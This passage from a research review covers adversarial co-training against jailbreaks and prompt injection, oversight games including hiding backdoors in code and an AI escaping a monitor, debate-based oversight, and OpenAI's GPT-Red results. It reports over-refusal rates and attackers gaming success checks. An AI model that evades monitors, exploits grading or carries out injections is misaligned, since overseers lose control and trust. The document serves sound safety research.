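It is also hard to say whether AdvGRPO or AdvGame produces the better defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's figures from the original study, but the two teams got different results for the same untrained Qwen model, which scored 85.9 per cent on WildJailbreak in one study and 69.6 per cent in the other. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, AdvGRPO's defender answered 95.6 per cent and AdvGame's answered 81.2 per cent. Neither method changed this rate much, since the untrained model answered 95.6 per cent in the AdvGRPO study and 82.4 per cent in the AdvGame study.

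A weak attacker may also make a defender refuse too much. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 98.8, whereas the Qwen defender fell only from 100 to 94.4. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker could not produce enough convincing examples of harmless requests that look harmful. When they ran Self-RedTeam on Llama, they saw a similar drop, to 72.8 per cent. However, Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for Self-RedTeam on the same Llama model when they mixed in ordinary examples, so over-refusal is not inevitable with a Llama attacker.

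### Attackers that repeat themselves

A defender may learn little from an attacker that always wins in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a narrow set of framings. GRPO rewards whatever works reliably and gives no extra reward for trying an alternative that works equally well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two remedies meant to keep the attacker's choice of words varied. The first, a bonus for unpredictability, increased variety slightly but cut attack success from 83.9 to 73.4 per cent, and a somewhat larger bonus made the output incoherent. The second, which rebalances the updates to keep unpredictability steady, had almost no effect on either measure. In both cases the attacker mostly varied its phrasing rather than its strategy, and they suggest rewarding new strategies directly. For now, they use the version of the defender saved when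 the attack reward levels off, because further training risks fitting it too closely to the few kinds of attack the attacker repeats.

Those comparisons used a frozen defender, and Liu and colleagues also saw variety collapse in that setting, where 86.3 per cent of their attacker's prompts relied on a single tactic. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent, presumably because the defender learned to resist each one in turn. The attacks were least varied of all in self-play when the models did not reason before each move. OpenAI found that including many different defenders also kept its attacker from settling on one universal attack. A single learning defender may not be enough to keep attacks varied under GRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their co-trained defender remained weak on DAN, a collection of prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards, because the attacks in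 training were too narrow.

A rising attack success rate can hide this kind of decline. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained through three rounds. The attacker made more attempts, and its raw success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and then 0.76. But the average rating for how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5, and a second measure of success fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

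### How attack and defence scale

None of these experiments varies the strength of both sides over a wide range. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR AI did so in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) by simplifying the problem. They worked mainly with classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Their attackers were search procedures that add text to an input until the classifier gets it wrong. These attackers don't learn, but researchers can make them stronger by running them for longer.

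In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, this cut the attack success rate from above 90 to below 20 per cent in five rounds. Increasing model size alone was a much less reliable defence. Before adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

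Howe and colleagues compared the two sides by working out how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate after the defender has used a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this gives roughly a straight line for each model size. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker must double its own to maintain that success rate. The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so the attacker had the advantage. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41 per cent more computing power each time the defender doubled its own.

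The slope compares rates of growth at a fixed model size. Larger models took more compute to attack, and their lines lay further towards the defender's side of the graph. Howe and colleagues therefore forecast that defence could gain the advantage in the long run if this shift continues as models and adversarial training grow, but they did not observe the crossover. The forecast also assumes that the defender has trained against the attack it will face, and the slopes were worse for defence when the attack was new.

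In co-training, an attacker and defender that seem evenly matched may not stay so. If both sides double their computing power while the model stays the same size, attack success rises.

### Defenders against other attackers

Paulus and colleagues tested finished Qwen defenders against AdvGame's own attacker and three established attack programs. PAIR and TAP use language models to write readable prompts. GCG searches for text with the help of the defender's weights, and the result need not be readable. Success rates in per cent were:

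| Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam defender | AdvGame defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame's defender did as well against PAIR and TAP as against the attacker it had trained with, which is good evidence that it learned something general about readable attacks. GCG, whose attacks are unreadable, succeeded more than twice as often as these attackers. AdvGame's defender did much better than Self-RedTeam's against readable attacks but no better against GCG. Paulus and colleagues had chosen to limit their training to readable text, so their own attacker could not have revealed this weakness.

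Self-play also left the defender vulnerable in longer conversations. Liu and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter defender with X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans attacks over several turns. With ten plans for each of 50 harmful behaviours, X-Teaming succeeded on 66 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent before self-play, a difference of five behaviours. Ten attempts are a harder test than one, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the defender's near-perfect record in training, but it shows that the record is a poor guide to how the defender handles a persistent attacker with a different method.

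Even a small change to a familiar attack can defeat a trained defender. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attack text added at the end of the input, then tested them with the text in other positions. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the text came nine-tenths of the way through the input, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. They ran that last test with only one random seed.

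Training against a weak attacker carries over even less reliably. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early report from the same team, found that training against randomly chosen text helped against GCG, but only in the larger models. The 2025 study, which covered models more than ten times as large, found that smaller models benefited more. Even in those, GCG's success rate fell only from above 95 per cent to just under 75 per cent.

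## Tests between finished models of unequal strength

Co-training experiments rarely cover a wide range of capability gaps, because every new pair of models needs its own training run. Pairing finished models takes far less compute and lets researchers set the gap directly. However, neither model has trained against the other, and a model usually misbehaves only because it has been prompted to. A weak overseer's success in these tests is therefore limited evidence that it would also succeed during a long training run. Failure is stronger evidence that it would fail there too, because it lost to an opponent that had never trained against it.

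### Separate ratings for the two sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually more capable model that tries to get past it. They had language models play each other in both roles, then gave each model two Elo ratings, one for overseeing and one for being overseen. Elo ratings come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

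1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so it wins half its games against an equal and 9.1 per cent against an opponent 400 points ahead.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at any one game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once nothing was left to learn.

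A toy game showed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 is certain to win, because the opponent must then say a number from 17 to 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of these. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers. The models wrote programs to play the game, and once a model had found this strategy, greater general ability gave it no further advantage.

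The upper plateau bears on whether a checker has to keep pace with the other side or only has to be good enough at the task, a question that Kirchner and colleagues' experiment left open. If a task has a ceiling and the overseer reaches it, a stronger opponent can't do any better than a competent one. The difference between the two sides keeps mattering on tasks without a ceiling in reach. Engels and colleagues assume there is no ceiling when they estimate the chance of successful oversight.

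### Four oversight games

The main experiments used four games. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the overseer plays its monitor, and a third model narrates.

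The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the most capable model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimate includes intermediate overseers where they raise that chance.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
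| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is close to guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. This makes its lead over the other games much less impressive, because random play almost never wins those. The ratings for Debate come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two other sets of questions gave similar trends, but on a fourth neither side's rating changed much with general ability.

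The line in Backdoor Code is steep because more of the stronger models' altered programs worked, so those models won more often. Among the programs that worked, the stronger models' flaws were no harder to spot. The game therefore shows that better programmers write more working programs, but not that they are better at hiding flaws. The estimate of 10.0 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the games, in which even the strongest models won barely half the time against the weakest overseers. The estimate comes from lines fitted to the ratings, not from counting games, and when the two lines have different slopes, it depends on where along them the comparison starts.

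In Wargames, the narrator decides who wins, so the results partly reflect how it tends to tell stories. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12 per cent of the stories. Engels and colleagues tried stricter rules to see whether more capable models would then escape more often, but the results hardly changed. They acknowledge that escaping in the game is very different from a real escape.

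### Why the slopes matter

Suppose the overseer has general ability *g* and the model it oversees has *g* + Δ. If the overseer's rating rises by *m* points for each point of general ability and the other model's by *n* points, the overseen model's lead is

*c* + *n*Δ + (*n* − *m*)*g*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the game. The gap Δ counts only after multiplication by *n*. If *n* is zero, as it roughly is in Debate, the gap makes no difference, because a more capable debater is no better at beating the judge.

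The last term describes what happens when both sides improve together. Suppose *m* is 0.5, *n* is 1 and the two sides are evenly matched in the game. If both gain 1,000 points of general ability, the overseer falls 500 points behind in the game and its chance of winning drops from 50 to about 5 per cent. With the slopes reversed, its chance would rise to about 95 per cent. The overseer may therefore fall behind in the game even if developers keep the gap in general ability constant. Developers whose overseer has the steeper slope may be able to let that gap widen.

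The constant matters as well as the slopes. In Wargames the slopes favour the overseer, but the overseer starts so far behind that oversight succeeds least often of the four. Favourable slopes help only if the models improve enough to make up that difference.

Howe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about attack and defence by comparing how much each side gains from extra computing power. But their defenders learned from the attacks, whereas the lines here describe models that never adapted to each other. Training could change either slope. For example, a model trained to beat one judge might no longer have a flat line in Debate.

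### Chains of overseers

If the gap in strength is too wide for one overseer, developers could use nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step must succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

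Suppose the gap is 400 points and both slopes equal 1. In the first case, neither role has a head start, so an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. A single overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 5.8 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case.

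Now suppose the game favours overseers by 400 points. A single overseer is level with its opponent and succeeds half the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, each overseer is 300 points ahead, but all four must succeed, so the chain's success rate drops to 52 per cent.

| Steps | No head start | 400-point head start | 800-point head start |
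|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% | 93% |

When the head start is very large, the best number of steps approaches the gap multiplied by (ln 10)/400. For a gap of 400 points, that is about 2.3, so two or three steps are enough.

Chains help far more when both the gap and the head start are large. With a gap of 2,000 points and a head start of 1,500, the same formula gives a single overseer a 5 per cent chance of success and a chain of ten a chance above 99 per cent. This may be the best argument for chaining, but it assumes that the head start stays at 1,500 points across the whole gap. If the overseen side's slope were 1.5 instead of 1, the head start would shrink by 1,000 points.

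The calculation also assumes that a model is trustworthy enough to oversee the next model once its own overseer has beaten it in one game. The experiments did not test this, because they measured single games rather than chains of them. In a chain, a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more likely. For instance, a model that slipped past its overseer might approve a successor it should have stopped.

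Success rates that seem high can also be inadequate if developers have to repeat oversight many times. If each round succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure falls below half after 69 rounds.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate between untrained models has a longer record than the other three games. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate helped judges who could not read the story under discussion. Another study that year found smaller gains when judges had the same information as the debaters. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the approach further in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

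Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results in February 2026. Debate did worse than a single consultant in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did as well or better when they saw the proposed answers without any arguments. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible.

In May they published a more encouraging study with Naman Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. For comparison, the strong model also defended its solution without a critic, a setup called consultancy. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles.

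| Task | Strong model and judge | Solved alone: strong model | Solved alone: judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
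| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The gains of 1.4 and −0.2 points are indistinguishable from zero. The range in the first row comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. The judge working without a critic scored higher with the simpler version than with the other, which left less room for debate to improve its score.

The size of the capability gap does not explain these results. On programming, the first two pairs had almost the same gap in solving ability, about 9 points, but debate clearly helped only one of them. Debate did not help the pair with the widest gap.

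Elasky and colleagues instead propose two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims. All three pairs that benefited met both conditions, and the other two met neither. In those two, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

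For debate to help, the critic has to know something that the judge does not. It is not enough for checking to be easier than solving, because every strong model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, including in the pairs where debate had no effect.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. This would also be useful in training. Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing. Verdicts with and without replies agreed in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, so nearly all of the critic's effect came from its opening statement.

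These conclusions rest on five pairs of models, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming tasks. The judge and the critic always came from the same model family and may have shared blind spots.

### A dispute over the score

The gains in the table use macro-F1. With TP (correct answers accepted), FP (wrong answers accepted) and FN (correct answers rejected) as in the MCC, the F1 score for correct answers is

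2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The score for wrong answers swaps the two kinds, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

One debate researcher objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even if the judge has learned nothing. When half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts half of all answers at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90 per cent at random has only 0.40. A lone consultant makes judges accept more answers, so debate could seem better just by making them accept fewer.

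Ordinary accuracy and macro-F1 can mislead in opposite ways. Without a critic, the Claude judge accepted every solution, which gave it an accuracy of 60.8 per cent, because that share of the solutions was correct, but a macro-F1 of 0.378. On the three successful pairs, debate raised ordinary accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points. It raised balanced accuracy by 13.1 to 14.3 points. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, so a judge that guesses at random scores 50 per cent however often it accepts solutions. Debate therefore helped on these pairs by either measure of accuracy, though the size of the gain depends on the measure.

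Adding mathematics problems later brought the total to eight combinations of models and tasks, and debate beat consultancy on five. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss pair, the judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with a consultant. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate had only avoided the harm that one-sided persuasion did.

The same researcher also objected that the critic was not really an adversary, because it chose its own side and nobody rewarded it for winning. This objection matters more for safety than the choice of score. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. The judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong, although problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. An honest critic with better judgement can make up for a weak judge, but a judge that copies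 its critic has little protection if the critic is dishonest.

### Human judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with each side required to defend an assigned claim. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never flew, for example, will probably also be wrong about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

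The project had 507 participants. Reading a debate raised accuracy to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single consultant changed it from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When several people's answers were combined, with more weight for the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further.

Results for AI judges depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

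People's accuracy improved more than the commercial models' but remained well below it. The models' training had probably covered many of the facts already, leaving little room for improvement. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic, starting accuracy dropped to around 50 per cent. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Claude judges assigned a true belief became slightly more accurate and those assigned a false one slightly less, as if debate had reinforced the assigned beliefs. The paper's title is too sweeping in saying that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments, because some did.

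AI panels of seven judges were also no more accurate than panels of three. In seven-judge panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels with different models and personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Zhou likewise found that extra judges gave little protection when they made the same mistakes, so the variety of judges seems to matter more than their number.

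Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is intermediate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. However, the human judges benefited even though their gap was presumably the widest. The suggestion remains tentative because the judges also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not vary the gap on its own.

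### Letting the stronger models settle it

If a judge is too weak to decide between two arguments, the stronger models can also try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions where two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Small models, GPT-4o-mini and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then gave the final answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

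| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Judges chose between two answers, one of them right, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. On average, debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did better, especially with the weakest judges. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with the first pair, debate came out slightly ahead.

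The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed almost nothing to this success. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its weakness made little difference.

The results therefore depend on whether the stronger models switch answers mainly when their own are wrong. According to the study's tallies, GPT-4o switched to Claude's answer about 86 per cent of the time when its own was right and about 87 per cent of the time when its own was wrong, so Claude in effect chose the pair's answer. Kimi K2 abandoned right answers 27 per cent of the time and wrong ones 48 per cent. This difference may be why its pair was the only one to beat its better member.

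A fair test of any such method is whether it beats trusting the better model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise this issue for human evaluators in *Confirmation Bias*. They reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show a benefit from a simple oversight method, and asked whether people would have done as well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. Disagreement resolution did not beat trusting the better model overall, though it narrowly did so with one pair of models. Trusting the better model requires knowing which one it is, but developers can often find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

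Deferring is safe only if the stronger models are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that they are, and say that a dishonest model would undermine both their method and debate. Such a model could get a wrong answer accepted just by persuading its partner, since the judge would then almost certainly agree. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o would have been very easy to persuade.

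## Adversarial training of models in public use

The developer of a public model can't choose who attacks it, and attackers can adapt to its defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) showed that adaptive attackers can get past defences that hold up against a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained a strong attacker of its own, GPT-Red, and used it to harden GPT-5.6, a model family it released in July 2026. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

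GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, feeding a model instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants. In a direct injection, a user types the instructions into the chat, while in an indirect one, they are in something the model reads as it works, such as a web page or an email. Indirect injections are especially dangerous for agents, models that act through tools, because an agent that reads a malicious email may also be able to send files.

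### Keeping the attacker and defenders in balance

OpenAI calls its method self-play, but it is really co-training because the attacker and the defenders are separate models. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as finding an answer in a set of files. The attacker receives a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It may change only one tool response or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times and see the responses before submitting one final attack. The defender encounters this attack partway through its task, and both models learn from the outcome.

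In AdvGRPO, the defender dominated when the attacker started untrained. By contrast, OpenAI started its attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Programs and language models check each of GPT-Red's attacks, and it gets no reward if it broke the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach. Without these checks, it could beat any defender by cheating.

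The defenders must still finish their original task, so they can't win by refusing to work. They also differ from one another, because attackers that faced a single defender in preliminary runs often suffered mode collapse. In a separate test, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to target each defender's particular weaknesses.

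### What the controlled runs found

OpenAI studied the method in smaller runs on direct injections, using one of the smaller GPT-5 models as the defender. The attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy, dipped when the defender learned to resist it, and then rose again. The attacks began as crude attempts to override instructions and became more complex late in the runs.

The same ups and downs could occur if both sides kept forgetting and relearning old tricks. OpenAI checked for this by pairing attackers saved at different points in the run with earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, which suggests they were adding to their skills. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it had trained against and was more likely to repeat itself.

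The most useful comparison, from OpenAI, is between defenders trained against three different attackers. The first attacker was a frozen model that followed a prompt, the second was a frozen model that could test and refine its attacks, and the third learned during the run. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests it had not trained on. In AdvGame, an attacker that never learned to attack still provided most of the benefit. OpenAI's result is better evidence for training the attacker, though it comes from a narrower set of tasks.

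OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 was not part of this contest. It trained against an attacker that was no longer learning, though one much stronger than a prompted model. The controlled runs are more direct evidence for the way OpenAI built GPT-Red than for the way it trained GPT-5.6.

### How GPT-5.6 performed

OpenAI first compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in the competition, and that every model proved vulnerable. OpenAI reports that in its copy of the scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent and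 people in 13 per cent. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Some of GPT-Red's advantage therefore probably comes from testing drafts, not from its training.

GPT-Red could also attack a working product. After practising on a simulation, it got an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

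The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI used:

| Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New direct injections by GPT-Red | About 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks, data sets and a whole type of task kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
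| People's attacks from the competition | The model resisted all of them |

The second row includes every attempt, even the many that fail while GPT-Red searches for a weakness. The third row is a harder test. For part of it, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also kept all agentic coding tasks out of the training. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, among some of the strongest attacks, more than 90 per cent worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23 per cent on GPT-5.6. OpenAI writes that robustness "remains far from solved".

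Readers can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it. For direct injections, OpenAI mainly compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which differs from it in many other ways. OpenAI's technical paper says GPT-5.2 was the first of its products trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, but the company's announcement says it was GPT-5.3.

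This discrepancy matters because some of the largest gains came early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 per cent of known attacks through connected services such as email, while GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 per cent. If the announcement is right, GPT-Red's predecessors did not contribute to that jump. On a harder set of attacks, through search and other tools, the rate rose more gradually, from 42.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 56.8 for GPT-5.2, 69.7 for GPT-5.4 and 91.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the new family.

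OpenAI also decides what counts as a successful attack, and its attackers learned to exploit that definition. In one case, a defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check marked the defender as having failed. One of the tests of GPT-5.6 consists of edge cases like this, so a better score may partly mean that the model has learned to satisfy the checks. For results added to the system card in August, OpenAI revised the grading to remove ambiguities and make it harder to exploit.

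OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and lost capability, and reports that its ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

### Tests by other organisations

Anthropic, a competitor, reports a less favourable benchmark result in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Its 1,130 attacks, which people found in 28 new scenarios, were selected because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly less than the 20.8 per cent against GPT-5.5, and 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5.

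The three GPT-5.6 models even come out in the opposite order from OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, whose results TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists:

| Model | OpenAI's test, success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

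The reversed order is striking even though the percentages in the two columns measure different things. The scenarios differ, and people's attacks may exploit weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't look for. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison and helped to build the benchmark, though it tested its own models without their extra safeguards. The small difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that adversarial training failed, since GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. But it suggests that the large gains OpenAI measured between those two models don't carry over fully to attacks from other sources.

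A low success rate per attempt may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes this point about GPT-5.6 and compares it with Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks broke through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. The reported figures are lower, evidently because some situations resist attack much better than others.

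Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show the same effect at lower rates. Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan trained partly by reinforcement learning, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. Shade had been optimised against earlier models, so an attacker trained directly on Opus 5 might do better.

Anthropic's results also vary widely by type of task. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts in the coding scenarios but 29.7 per cent when the model used a web browser. Two further safeguards, one that inspects incoming material and another that can block dangerous actions, cut the browser figure to zero across 129 scenarios. Developers can therefore protect a product even when an attack succeeds against the model, as long as the same attack doesn't also defeat the other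 safeguards.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in an independent test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model help with something it should refuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR AI's attempts to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attempt, and FAR AI estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked reliably across requests would cost at least $14,000. But GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, and when OpenAI tested Sol without its surrounding safeguards, it was about as resistant to them as GPT-5.5. Much of Sol's resistance in FAR AI's test may come from the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside it and from OpenAI's separate automated search for jailbreaks.

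### What could stop the flywheel

OpenAI expects GPT-Red to start a "flywheel", in which more robust models give the next attacker a better learning signal, and that attacker makes the next models more robust. Most of the evidence so far is for the second step, in which the attacker makes models more robust. In the controlled runs, attackers also improved as their opponents improved. But GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its results don't show whether training against GPT-5.6 would produce a stronger attacker.

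A very robust defender could instead leave the attacker with too few successes to learn from. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt per episode and training compares episodes in groups of 16. If each attempt succeeds 0.05 per cent of the time, as GPT-Red's direct injections do against GPT-5.6 Sol, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain a success. If the attacker could test 100 independent drafts per episode, about 55 per cent of groups would contain one, although real drafts are unlikely to be independent. Letting GPT-Red test its drafts may therefore be as important for sustaining training as for finding attacks. Including older defenders also guarantees some successes, but those may teach the attacker little about beating the newest model.

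Grading errors matter more as real successes become rarer. At a success rate of 0.05 per cent, 10,000 attempts contain five real successes. If the checker wrongly reports success in 0.1 per cent of the failures, it adds about ten false ones, so about two-thirds of the attacker's rewards come from mistakes. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on people's attacks from the competition, the checker recorded one success, which human inspection found to be a grading error. Such errors are easy to correct in an evaluation, but inspecting every reward in a large training run would be much harder.

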